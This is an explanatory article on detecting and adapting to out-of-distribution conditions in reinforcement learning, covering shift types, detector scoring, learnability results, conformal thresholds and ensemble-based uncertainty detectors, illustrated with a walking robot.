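# Out-of-distribution detection and adaptation in reinforcement learning

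## What makes a situation new to a trained agent

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Its uses include robots, industrial control and game playing. An agent usually learns in one set of conditions, often a simulator, and then works in another. Conditions that differ from those in training are called out-of-distribution (OOD). OOD detection means noticing them while the agent is at work, and adaptation means changing the agent's behaviour to suit them. Both depend on information about what has changed. Sometimes the agent never receives that information, or the information is lost inside its network, and it is then unclear how much a detector or an update can still do.

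### A walking robot in the terms of the field

For example, a four-legged robot might learn to walk on flat, dry ground. Its *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including joint angles, speeds, the tilt of the body, the load on its back and the friction under each foot. Its *observation* is the part of the state that its sensors capture, such as joint angles, tilt and a camera image, but not friction. The robot takes an *action*, a set of motor torques, fifty times a second, and the world moves to a new state each time. A state, the action taken in it and the state that follows make up one *transition*. During training, the robot also receives a *reward* for each transition, here a number that rises with forward speed, decreases with energy use and drops sharply if the robot falls over.

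The *policy* is the rule that picks the actions. In symbols, π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward delayed by a hundred steps (two seconds, for this robot) is worth about 37% of its undiscounted value.

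Many methods also train a *critic*, a network that predicts the return after an action. After each transition, the training procedure compares the critic's earlier prediction with the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. This corrects the critic only in states the robot visits or similar ones. Elsewhere the critic extrapolates, and its output need not indicate that it is doing so.

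A *Markov decision process* (MDP) combines these pieces: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, lists its assumptions: the agent observes the whole state, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the transition and reward functions stay the same over time. Our robot cannot measure friction, so it never observes the whole state, and its problem is called a *partially observable* MDP. The first frosty morning breaks the third assumption too, because the transition function changes and the torques that used to carry the robot forward make it slip.

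### Why one error can lead to more

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) argue in *OOD-RL-Bench* that RL needs its own tests of OOD detection because the policy helps to generate its future inputs. An image classifier's mistake, by contrast, has no influence on the next image it receives. If a walking robot's foot lands short, its body leans slightly further than it ever did in training. The policy wasn't trained on that lean, so its torques may be wrong and make the robot lean even further.

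Researchers have worked out this effect most fully for imitation learning, where an agent copies an expert's recorded actions instead of seeking reward. Supervised learning normally assumes that inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), imitation often violates that assumption because the demonstrations cover the states the expert visited, but the learner encounters the states its own policy leads to. The learner's accuracy falls as these states become less familiar (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025).

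Suppose the policy errs once in a thousand steps while it stays among familiar states, and an episode lasts a hundred steps. If errors had no after-effects, we would expect 0.1 wrong steps per episode. If the first error instead makes every later step wrong, we would expect about 5. Doubling the length of the episode doubles the first figure and nearly quadruples the second. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) gives the general result that the bound on an imitator's lost reward grows with H², where H is the number of steps. The known remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a cycle in which the robot runs its own policy, an expert supplies the correct action for each state the robot reached, and training resumes on the enlarged data. This replaces H² with μH in the bound, provided that recovering from a single mistake never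 loses more than some amount μ of reward.

An RL agent is somewhat better prepared for its own mistakes than an imitator, because it trains on the states its own actions lead to, including stumbles. But a robot trained on flat, dry ground has practiced recovering only from the stumbles that happen there. On ice, it gets into postures it never had to recover from in training.

### Kinds of shift

In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) divide one step of interaction into five parts, each of which can change on its own: where the agent starts, what it observes of the state, how the deployed system turns the policy into actions, how the world responds, and what earns reward. Most experiments in the field fall into four more everyday categories.

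A *sensor fault* changes what the agent observes but not the world itself. The robot's tilt sensor may become noisy or drop out, or a software bug may mix up which reading belongs to which joint. Real sensor faults tend to persist. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a smudge on a camera lens, which causes the same systematic error in a series of readings. Most earlier benchmarks instead added fresh random noise at each step.

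*Changed dynamics* means that the same action in the same state has a different result than it did in training. Causes include ice, a heavy load, and a motor stuck on one command. The change may also be gradual, as when a joint loses its lubricant, and then the first few hundred steps look almost normal.

*Changed rules* are a special case in which a specific interaction works differently while everything else stays the same. In Balloch's test environments, a door that used to open with a yellow key opens only with a blue one, or lava that used to end the episode becomes safe to walk on. A similar change for the robot would be having to pull a gate that it used to push. In the lava example, an agent that keeps avoiding the lava performs as well as before and gets no hint that a shorter route has opened.

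A *changed goal* alters what earns reward but not the physics. The robot learned to walk fast, and its owner now wants it to carry a full glass of water. Every observation and transition may look as it did in training. If the robot receives no rewards during use, as is usual, it has no data from which to detect the change.

Different kinds of shift can also occur together. Nasvytis and colleagues describe a self-driving car in a hailstorm, where the ice both spoils the camera images and makes the road slippery. Wibowo and colleagues leave open the problem of working out from the data which part has changed, and they warn that robustness to one kind of shift does not establish robustness to another.

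### What the papers call it

This literature uses its terms inconsistently, which affects how one should read its claims. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) complained that the field had no common understanding of OOD. Part of the difficulty is that work on classifiers sorts anomalies by whether the labels change or only the inputs, and RL has no labels. Haider and colleagues therefore proposed reserving "OOD" for severe changes to the MDP, in particular to its transition function. On their account, sensor noise does not count because it only makes the environment partially observable.

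Nasvytis and colleagues objected that this left no good name for the sensor faults that much earlier work had studied. They call a change in the observations a *sensory anomaly* and a change in the dynamics a *semantic anomaly*, and use "generalized OOD detection" for detecting either. A changed goal fits neither category. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use OOD even more broadly, to cover anomaly, novelty and outlier detection. "Novelty" has a narrower sense in Balloch's work, where it means a sudden and unforeseeable change that turns one environment into another, which excludes gradual changes such as a slowly wearing joint. Wibowo and colleagues also distinguish changes by timing, using OOD for a difference between training and use and *non-stationarity* for a change during ongoing interaction.

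The broad sense of OOD seems the most useful, as long as researchers report the kind of shift behind each result. A detector that does well on OOD as Haider and colleagues define it may be useless for detecting a dirty camera lens.

A situation can also be new relative to the conditions a system was designed for, the data it was trained on, or what the model learned from that data. Hodge and colleagues start from the *operational design domain*, the range of conditions for which engineers claim that a system is safe, and use the example of a car that reads traffic signs. If the car was built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside its domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training images may include too few examples for the model to learn it. Even when the data contains a sign, the model may fail to learn it because of how its developers tuned the training. A detector that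 compares new inputs with the training data has a fair chance of flagging the Chinese sign, but very little chance of flagging a sign that the data contained and the model failed to learn.

### Where the relevant fact is

The robot's network turns each observation into a set of internal features, its *representation*, and bases its actions on those. For any fact that matters to the robot's success, we can ask whether the inputs contain it and, if so, whether the representation keeps it. This gives four cases.

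**The change is both observed and represented.** The robot measures its own tilt, and its features vary with tilt because balance depends on it. On a steep slope, the features take values outside their training range. A detector can use this change, whether it reads the raw sensors or the features, and so can any procedure that updates the policy.

**Observed but not represented.** Frost is visible in the camera image, but the floor's appearance never affected reward during training, so the network may have learned to ignore it and to produce nearly the same features for frosty and dry ground. (The usual example of a policy that did not learn to depend on what its designers cared about is the agent trained on the video game CoinRun, where the coin always lay at the end of the level.) A detector that uses these features will then miss the frost. One that uses the image might detect it, but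 may also flag irrelevant changes, such as a different carpet.

Some changes can't be observed directly but can be inferred from recent experience. A robot without a friction sensor can infer friction from a few steps of commanded torques and the resulting movements. In Mittag and colleagues' delayed-observation fault, the detector receives readings that are up to ten steps old. Each reading looks ordinary on its own, so the detector can find the fault only by comparing it with recent actions or earlier readings. The agent's behaviour also affects what it can infer. Balloch's agent cannot see that the yellow key has stopped working and finds out only by trying it, and a robot that stands still learns nothing about friction.

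**Unobserved and not inferable.** The robot cannot sense from the bank whether the ice on a pond is thick enough to bear its weight. Its experience up to that point would be the same in either case, so it cannot infer the answer from that experience. The first crack would reveal that the ice is too thin, but too late to be of use. The changed goal also belongs in this category if nothing in the robot's inputs reflects what the owner now wants.

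Which group a fact belongs to depends on the agent's equipment and can change from moment to moment. A friction sensor in each foot would move the ice underfoot from the third group to the first, assuming the network uses the new reading. A longer memory can let the agent infer a fact that is missing from a single observation.

### How to score a detector

A detector gives each step an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose it gives five normal steps the scores 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. A fault then begins, and the next five steps score 4, 7, 8, 10 and 12, in that order.

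AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random anomalous step scores above a random normal one. There are 25 pairs to compare, and the anomalous step has the higher score in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. Chance would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. No threshold enters into this calculation. An alarm needs one, and the choice makes a large difference:

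| Threshold | Normal steps that raise an alarm | Anomalous steps that raise an alarm | Delay before the first true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 steps |
| 6.5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 step |
| 3.5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | none |

The second column is the *false-alarm rate* (or false-positive rate) and the last is the *detection delay*. Papers often fix the share of anomalous steps that the detector must catch, commonly at 95%, and report the resulting false-alarm rate. In this example, the detector would have to catch all five, which gives a false-alarm rate of 60%. None of these three settings would satisfy someone running the robot, even though the AUROC is a respectable 0.80.

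Several conventions affect what the published figures mean. A false-alarm rate of 1% per step would stop our robot every two seconds on average. Nasvytis and colleagues use a far stricter threshold, set so that about 1% of whole fault-free episodes raise an alarm. When a detector never raises an alarm, both they and Mittag and colleagues record the end of the episode as its detection time, so a long average delay may reflect many missed anomalies rather than slow detection. Nasvytis and colleagues also report whichever is larger, the AUROC or one minus the AUROC. This gives credit to a detector that reliably scores anomalies *lower* than normal steps, although a user would have to know the direction beforehand to use it. Some scores drift upwards during an episode, so Mittag and colleagues prefer to compare a faulty run with a normal one at the same time step.

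### What the agent can do about it

An agent should carry on when a shift is too small to matter. Haider and colleagues therefore expect a detector to raise an alarm when a change is severe and the policy performs worse, but not when the change is minor and the policy performs as before. They mostly leave aside the range in between, where a threshold is hardest to set. Designers can widen the range of harmless changes by training on more varied conditions, though Balloch doubts that anyone can cover every change that might occur in a complex environment.

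An agent that detects a new situation can hand over control to a slower or more cautious controller, or stop. Nasvytis and colleagues mention a self-driving car that parks at the roadside. A walking robot could sit down. This works only if the alarm comes while the robot can still sit down safely, so detection delay matters more here than AUROC.

An agent can adapt by updating its policy on data from the new conditions. Balloch points out that this does not strictly require detecting the change, since an agent can keep learning all the time. But training on new data can overwrite what the network learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A robot that has adjusted to ice, for example, may walk worse on dry ground. The agent also performs badly while it gathers the data it needs.

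The robot can also ask a person for help. The expert in DAgger answers questions about states the robot has reached, and a human operator could do the same during use. Asking takes somebody's time, and the robot needs some basis for deciding when to ask. But a person on the bank may know how thick the ice is, which the robot could not have worked out from its own sensors.

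## What theory says an agent can detect

### Two worlds that look the same

A detector computes its score only from the agent's history, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far. Suppose two environments, A and B, produce every possible history with the same probability, whatever policy the agent follows. An alarm rule that goes off in 3% of episodes in A will then also go off in 3% of episodes in B, because it receives the same inputs equally often. Its true-alarm rate equals its false-alarm rate at every threshold, so its AUROC is 0.5. More training data or a larger network can't change this. The policy also works from the history, so it will choose each action equally often in A and B.

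An agent that can't tell which world it is in can earn less than one that can. Suppose it must choose between two actions, L and R, and sees no rewards during use. L earns 10 in world A and −10 in world B, and R earns 0 in both. If B has probability p, L earns 10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p on average. An agent that knows which world it is in would play L in A and R in B, and earn 10(1 − p) on average.

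| P(B) | Always L | Always R | Informed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 4 |

Training at P(B) = 0.1 teaches the agent to play L, the best choice when it doesn't know which world it is in. It averages only 1 point per choice less than it would if it knew. If P(B) rises to 0.6 during use, nothing the agent observes changes, so it keeps playing L and averages 2 points per choice less than it would with R. A person who knew the new frequency could recover those 2 points by telling it to switch to R, and a sensor that identified the world would add another 4. A cautious designer could have the agent play R from the start, but that gives up an average of 8 points per choice while P(B) stays at 0.1.

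Both assumptions matter. If the agent saw its reward and the world stayed the same for a while, playing L once would reveal which world it was in. If A and B produce the same histories only under the agent's current policy, the agent might tell them apart by trying a different action, as when Balloch's agent tries the yellow key.

Most real shifts have at least a slight effect on the observations. At any threshold, the true-alarm rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B give to the same event. Suppose one of our walking robot's foot sensors reads above its usual median on 50% of steps on dry ground and on 55% of steps on ice. With one reading, a detector's true-alarm rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most 5 percentage points. With 400 independent readings, a detector that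 raises an alarm when more than 210 are high gives about 16% false alarms and 84% true ones. With 1,600 readings and a threshold of 840, the rates are about 2% and 98%. But collecting 1,600 readings at fifty a second takes 32 seconds, and the robot may have fallen by then.

Most of the theory of OOD detection concerns detectors that must judge each input separately. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that every such detector misses some novel distributions, even if it knows the normal distribution exactly. The detector reduces each input to a single score, and a novel distribution can produce the same distribution of scores as the normal one. For example, suppose a tilt sensor normally reads 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees equally often, and the detector scores each reading by how improbable it is. A sensor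 stuck at 3 degrees gets the same score at every step as a healthy one. A detector that compares successive readings would soon catch this fault, but it would miss other kinds of novelty. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing detectors makes sense only after one has specified which kinds of novelty matter.

The same limit applies to a detector that reads only a network's features, as with the frost that the robot's network ignores. An ordinary image classifier can come close to this limit, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect images of dogs as new by measuring how far their features were from the training features. This worked barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.537. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs,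 so its features for the two largely overlapped.

Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on features of both normal and novel images to estimate how much the features leave out. A deployed detector could not do this because it has no novel examples. Even this classifier could not fully separate normal from novel images on the harder datasets. They treat the remaining error as irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might do better. They also found that using only the most informative feature dimensions improved the AUROC of a distance-based detector by more than 10 points on average. But the best dimensions for one novel dataset were poor for others, so choosing them would require knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

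### Learning to detect from normal data alone

In practice, a detector also has to learn what is normal from a finite sample. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies when this can work for classifiers. The learner trains on independent draws from a distribution of normal inputs. During testing, an unknown share of the inputs comes from a novel distribution it has never sampled. OOD detection is defined as *learnable* for a collection of pairs of normal and novel distributions if some algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable error as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every pair.

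They prove that learnability requires the following condition for every value of α:

min R_α(h) = (1 − α) · min R_in(h) + α · min R_out(h)

Here h is a classifier from the available family, and R_in, R_out and R_α are its average losses on normal inputs, novel inputs and the mixture. Strictly, each minimum is an infimum, because classifiers may approach the lowest loss without reaching it. The left side is the best that a single classifier can do on the mixture. The right side is the best that two classifiers can do when one handles the normal inputs and the other handles the novel ones. The condition therefore means that a single classifier can do as well as two specialized ones.

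Overlap between normal and novel data breaks this condition and makes perfect detection impossible. Suppose normal readings are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and novel readings between 8 and 18. A classifier that labels every input normal makes no errors on normal inputs, and one that labels every input novel makes none on novel inputs, so the right side is zero. But a single detector must handle the readings between 8 and 10, which make up 20% of each group. If it accepts them, it misses 20% of the novel inputs and its overall error is 0.2α. If it rejects them, it raises false alarms on 20% of the normal inputs and its overall error is 0.2(1 − α).

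The learner can't tell which of these two options is better, because that depends on α, the fraction of inputs that are novel. If α is 10%, accepting the overlap gives an error of 0.02 and rejecting it gives 0.18. If α is 90%, the figures swap. Normal training data contains no information about α, so collecting more of it doesn't help.

Fang and colleagues find a similar obstacle for AUROC, even though it doesn't depend on α. One novel distribution might overlap with the low end of the normal range and another with the high end. A detector would have to treat low readings as the most suspicious in the first case and high readings in the second, and it can't learn from normal data which case it will face.

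In ordinary supervised learning, a learner can succeed with any family of classifiers of finite *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the family is. Fang and colleagues show that under mild conditions this is not enough for OOD detection, even when normal and novel data never overlap. For fully connected networks of sufficient size, detection in the no-overlap case is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but the number of possible images is so much larger than any training set that the result is little practical help. They also show that detection is learnable when a clear gap separates normal from novel data and the range of possible inputs is bounded. They leave open the harder case, in which normal and novel data are similar.

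### More hopeful results, with assumptions

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtain more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability from uniform to non-uniform. In *uniform* learnability, a number of training samples known in advance is enough to reach a given accuracy for any distributions in the collection. In *non-uniform* learnability, the algorithm draws samples until it has enough for the distribution it faces, and no single limit holds for all distributions.

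| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and novel regions don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has bounded size |
| No overlap, and the density of normal or of novel data changes only gradually | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has bounded size |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
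| As above, and normal data has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The negative result in the first row is stronger than Fang and colleagues' because it holds for any family of classifiers. Novel data might lie in the gaps between normal samples, however many samples there are. A detector that accepts inputs in these gaps risks missing novel ones, but rejecting them would also mean rejecting most normal inputs it hasn't seen. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no learning rule can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in all such cases. This bound is 25% when half of the inputs are novel.

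This problem can be solved if every novel input is more than a known distance τ from the normal region. Anything within τ of a normal training sample then can't be novel, so the detector accepts those inputs and flags everything else. It never misses a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the samples fill the normal region.

Convexity helps in a similar way. If the normal region is convex, every point between two normal samples is also normal, so the detector can accept the whole region that the samples enclose. This fails if nearly all normal data lies on the edge of a circle, because the samples then form the corners of a polygon that covers almost none of the edge, however many samples there are. Requiring the data to have a density rules out this extreme case, but the data can still lie so close to the edge that no fixed number of samples is enough.

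Someone must specify τ, or the limit on how fast the density changes, before the algorithms receive any data. A gap of τ is an assumption about novel data, which by definition nobody has when building the detector. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed on benchmarks because the data happens to have such favorable properties. That seems plausible, but it gives little reason to expect a robot's future surroundings to have them too.

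### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Both sets of results assume independent draws and a separate decision on each input. The negative results still apply to an RL agent that judges each observation separately, because an environment that produces independent observations is a special case of RL. But an agent usually gets many observations from the same altered environment. As with the foot sensor, it can distinguish two conditions from a long enough series even if each reading could have come from either. Overlap between single steps is therefore less of an obstacle in RL if the shift lasts and the agent has time to collect more observations.

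The overlap also depends on the kind of shift. In training, a door may never have stayed shut when the agent used the right key, so seeing this happen once is in principle enough to detect the shift. Ice is harder to detect because feet sometimes slip on dry ground too.

The positive results carry over less easily. Ten thousand consecutive steps of walking include many near-copies of the same stride, so a learner gets less information from them than from ten thousand independent samples. The distribution of normal states also depends on the policy. If the robot adopts a new gait, it will reach states far from its old training samples, and a detector that relies on distance will raise false alarms even though the environment hasn't changed.

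### A conformal threshold for transitions

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detector designed for RL and claims a statistical guarantee for it. The paper distinguishes two kinds of OOD execution. An execution is *environment-based* OOD if the transition function differs from the one in training, and *state-based* OOD if the agent reaches states that it rarely visited in training or whose outcomes are highly random.

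To cover both, they compare the next state s₂ with the average next state expected after s₁ based on training. A transition counts as OOD if the probability that the two differ exceeds a threshold δ. Taken literally, this definition would flag nearly every transition when states are continuous, because the next state almost never equals the average exactly. Their detector instead measures the size of an error. The definition also includes outcomes that were just as random in training, so an alarm can be correct under it even when nothing has changed.

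The method uses a *conditional variational autoencoder* (CVAE). This is a pair of networks, one of which compresses s₂ into a short code, given s₁, while the other tries to reconstruct s₂ from the code and s₁. It tends to reconstruct common transitions well and unfamiliar ones badly. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trained policy in the training environment and train N CVAEs on the transitions, each from different random starting weights. Prashant and colleagues use N = 5.
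2. Run the policy there for another M steps, record all M × N reconstruction errors, and sort them from smallest to largest.
3. Choose δ between 0 and 1 and use the error at that fraction of the sorted list as the threshold. At δ = 0.9, for example, 90% of the recorded errors lie at or below it.
4. During use, compute the N errors for each new transition and raise an alarm only if all of them reach the threshold.

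Because the CVAEs don't receive the action as a separate input, they learn what normally follows s₁ under one policy. If the policy changes, they need to be retrained.

Steps 2 and 3 use *conformal prediction*, which sets thresholds by ranking new scores among earlier ones. In its basic form, it requires the scores to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Given 999 errors from normal transitions, the error of a new normal transition is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has a 1% chance of exceeding the 990th smallest earlier error. *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (2024) gives the general result for prediction sets: a set designed to contain the true value with probability 1 − ε does so with probability between 1 − ε and 1 − ε + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration points.

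This kind of calculation limits *false* alarms. Prashant and colleagues claim that their threshold guarantees a *true*-alarm rate of 1 − δ, but their argument doesn't seem to establish that. The calibration errors all come from normal transitions, so they can't be used to predict how large the errors on abnormal ones will be. If an altered environment looks the same to the agent as the training environment, the detector will raise alarms at the same rate in both, whatever δ is.

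Under the added assumption that abnormal transitions produce errors at least as large as normal ones, each CVAE's error exceeds the threshold on at least about 1 − δ of abnormal transitions. But it also exceeds the threshold on about 1 − δ of normal ones, which would be 95% of normal steps at δ = 0.05. Requiring all five CVAEs to agree would reduce this to 77% if their errors were independent, but it would reduce the guaranteed detection rate just as much. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate comes with a high false-alarm rate, and present the ensemble as a way to reduce false alarms without losing the guarantee.

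A conformal threshold can limit false alarms, but experiments are needed to show how many real anomalies the detector catches. In four simulated control tasks, Prashant and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.81 for altered environments. These scores show that the errors carry some information about the changes, but AUROC doesn't depend on a particular threshold, so it doesn't test the limit on false alarms.

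### When successive steps depend on each other

Successive transitions are not exchangeable. A robot that stumbles stays in an unusual posture for several steps, so its large errors come one after another. Prashant and colleagues don't discuss this, but statisticians have studied the problem for time series in general.

*Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (2022) shows that the usual guarantee still holds, with a small loss of coverage, if the process is stationary (its statistics don't change over time) and events far apart in time are nearly independent. The loss depends on the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps before the process is nearly independent of its past. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) reports that an earlier analysis bounded the loss on the order of √(t/n), for mixing time t and n calibration points, but the loss in the 2025 paper's own example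 was closer to proportional to t/n.

If a robot has a mixing time t of 100 steps and n is 10,000 calibration steps, then √(t/n) is 10 percentage points and t/n is 1 point, ignoring constants. With a target false alarm rate of 1% of steps, an error of 10 points would make the guarantee useless, while an error of 1 point would allow the rate to double to 2%.

Dependence also affects how much the false-alarm rate varies between runs. With an average rate of 1%, the robot might raise 200 false alarms in one run of 10,000 steps and none in the next. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) derive the distribution of the coverage observed in a sample in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, which helps to judge whether an unusual rate is due to chance. They show that this distribution need not be Gaussian if dependence is very strong. They also bound the average error without the usual mixing assumptions, which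 they note can be hard to verify.

We can avoid this problem by calibrating on whole episodes. Suppose we run 99 fault-free episodes with independent restarts and record the highest score in each. If we set the threshold at the largest of these 99 values, a new fault-free episode has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it, however strongly the steps within an episode depend on each other. The per-episode threshold of Nasvytis and colleagues is based on a similar idea. But this approach needs far more data than calibrating on single steps, and some robots run for months without a restart. It also doesn't guarantee that the detector will notice a fault quickly, or at all.

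### When missing information does no harm

An agent loses nothing by failing to detect a change that doesn't affect how it should act. In the example with worlds A and B, suppose R earned −20 in both. The agent should then always play L, even though L's reward would differ by 20 points between the worlds. L would remain the best choice if P(B) rose from 0.1 to 0.6.

Bleile (2025), in *A Framework of Decision-Relevant Observability*, calls missing information of this kind *relatively ignorable*. In her medical example, a doctor can't see a patient's genetic markers. If the markers affect how fast the disease progresses but not which treatment works best, the doctor can choose correctly without them. But if they determine whether chemotherapy or immunotherapy works better, the missing information matters, because two patients with the same symptoms can need different treatments.

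Her formal definition requires only that an estimate have the same expected value with and without the missing variable. Suppose A and B are equally likely and R earns 0 again. L's expected reward is then 0 whether or not we include the world in the calculation, so the world is ignorable if we apply the definition to the value of each action separately. Yet an agent that knew which world it was in would earn 5 on average instead of 0. The agent in her examples is protected because they meet a stricter condition, that the best action is the same for every value of the missing variable.

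Bleile also presents a proof that *Q-learning* converges to the optimal policy under relative ignorability. Q-learning keeps a separate estimate of the return for each combination of observed state and action. Like a critic, it corrects each estimate using its own prediction for the next state, and it assumes that the agent will take the best action there. The proof requires, among other things, that the agent try every combination infinitely often.

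The stricter condition doesn't guarantee this result by itself. For example, suppose a robot can fasten the strap on its load, which earns 0, or skip this and earn 1 for saving time. It then climbs some stairs and earns 10 if the strap is fastened and 0 if it isn't, but it can't sense whether the strap is fastened. Fastening the strap earns more in total, and the robot has only one available action on the stairs, so the best action never depends on the missing variable. But Q-learning stores a single estimate for the stairs and uses it after both choices. Skipping the strap therefore looks better by 1, and the robot learns to skip it. A method that learned from the total reward of each episode would avoid this mistake.

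Bleile tests the idea in a two-by-two grid. The agent earns 10 for reaching the goal, loses 5 for entering a trap and loses 0.1 per step. It sees its position but not a second variable, the mode, which is either 0 or 1. In one version the mode has no effect, and moving right from the start is always best. In the other, mode 1 reverses every action, so "right" moves the agent left. After 1,000 episodes of Q-learning, the average return was 9.79 in the first version and 7.06 in the second.

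An agent that could see the mode would do equally well in both versions, since it would only have to swap its actions in mode 1 of the reversed version. So the difference of 2.73 is a rough measure of how much performance the agent loses by not seeing the mode. The first version is a very easy test because the mode has no effect there. In a harder test, the mode would change the rewards but not the best action, as the genetic markers do when they affect only how fast the disease progresses. Bleile notes that finding out whether a missing variable is ignorable takes domain knowledge or empirical checks. In the reversed version, if the mode stays the same for a whole episode, an agent with memory could identify the mode by checking which way its first move took it.

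## How detectors score states, transitions and sequences

Detectors for RL differ mainly in how much of the agent's experience goes into each score. Some score a single state, some a whole transition, and others a sequence of readings. This choice limits which shifts they can find. In Bleile's grid, for example, the agent could find out the mode from the result of a move, but not from its position alone.

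### A worked example

Suppose one sensor on our walking robot measures forward speed, scaled so that normal readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The latest reading is 0.8. About 42% of normal readings are at least this far from the mean, so a detector that scores single states would not flag it.

Now suppose a model of the robot's dynamics predicts a speed of 0.5 from the previous state and action, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reading is three standard deviations from this prediction, and only about 0.3% of normal outcomes would be that far off. How unusual the reading looks depends on the model's estimate of normal variation. If the predicted standard deviation were 0.3, the same reading would be unremarkable.

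A smaller error can still be informative if it persists, but only to a detector that combines several steps. Suppose the readings exceed the predictions by 0.1 on ten steps in a row. Each reading is only one standard deviation off, and about a third of normal steps deviate at least that much. But the average of ten independent errors has a standard deviation of only about 0.03, so an average error of 0.1 is again more than three standard deviations from zero.

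### Disagreement among value networks

Many agents already contain a critic, whose predicted returns are called *Q-values*. To build a detector from it, one can train several such networks with different random starting weights on different samples of the same experience. Where data is plentiful, the networks arrive at similar estimates. Elsewhere they have to extrapolate, and their estimates tend to differ. With K networks, the anomaly score of action a in state s is the variance of their estimates:

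Var(s, a) = (1/K) Σ Q_k(s, a)² − ((1/K) Σ Q_k(s, a))²

For example, if five networks estimate returns of 90, 91, 89, 90 and 90, the variance is 0.4, whereas estimates of 90, 60, 110, 75 and 40 have a variance of 580. The variance is meant to measure *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data accumulates. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the environment, such as a die roll, and more data doesn't reduce it.

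*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor et al., 2019) proposed using this score to detect OOD states. The paper assumes that epistemic uncertainty is high where training data is sparse, based on an earlier result that uncertainty is approximately inversely proportional to the density of the training data.

An experiment tested the idea on a 12 by 4 grid with a wall between the two halves. During training, the agent started in the left half and had to reach a target in the right half, losing 1 point per step and earning 100 for reaching the target. In the test, the agent started on the right and the target was on the left. The agent had entered the right half during training, but never with the target on the other side, so the combination of the two positions was new.

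They compared two ways of getting several estimates without training several complete networks. The *bootstrap* version has ten output heads on top of shared hidden layers, and each head learns from a random fifth of the data. The *dropout* version has one output and disables a random 5% of its neurons on each pass, so ten passes over the same state give ten slightly different estimates.

Throughout 10,000 training episodes, the bootstrap variance was higher in the mirrored grid than in the original one, and a threshold could have separated the two. Adding the output of a fixed, untrained network to each head widened the gap. The dropout variance did not fall reliably during training, and at some stages it was higher in the familiar grid than in the mirrored one. Sedlmeier and colleagues say this may be because the random variation from dropout doesn't shrink as data accumulates. But a version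 that learned its own dropout rates, which should have avoided this problem, was no more reliable. The experiment covers one small environment and averages the scores over whole episodes, so it doesn't show how often an alarm on a single step would be correct.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested similar scores in environments with changed physics. They trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cartpole) and to control a pendulum. They changed gravity, masses, lengths or forces, often by a factor of ten or more, and kept the versions in which the trained agent failed. They compared dropout, an ensemble of separate networks, and DropConnect, which disables random connections instead of neurons. The table gives the best AUROC they reported for each method and the change that produced it.

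| Method | Cartpole | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.993 (pole 4 times as long) | 0.619 (pole a tenth as long) |
| DropConnect | 0.992 (gravity 8 times as strong) | 0.726 (pole 5 times as long) |
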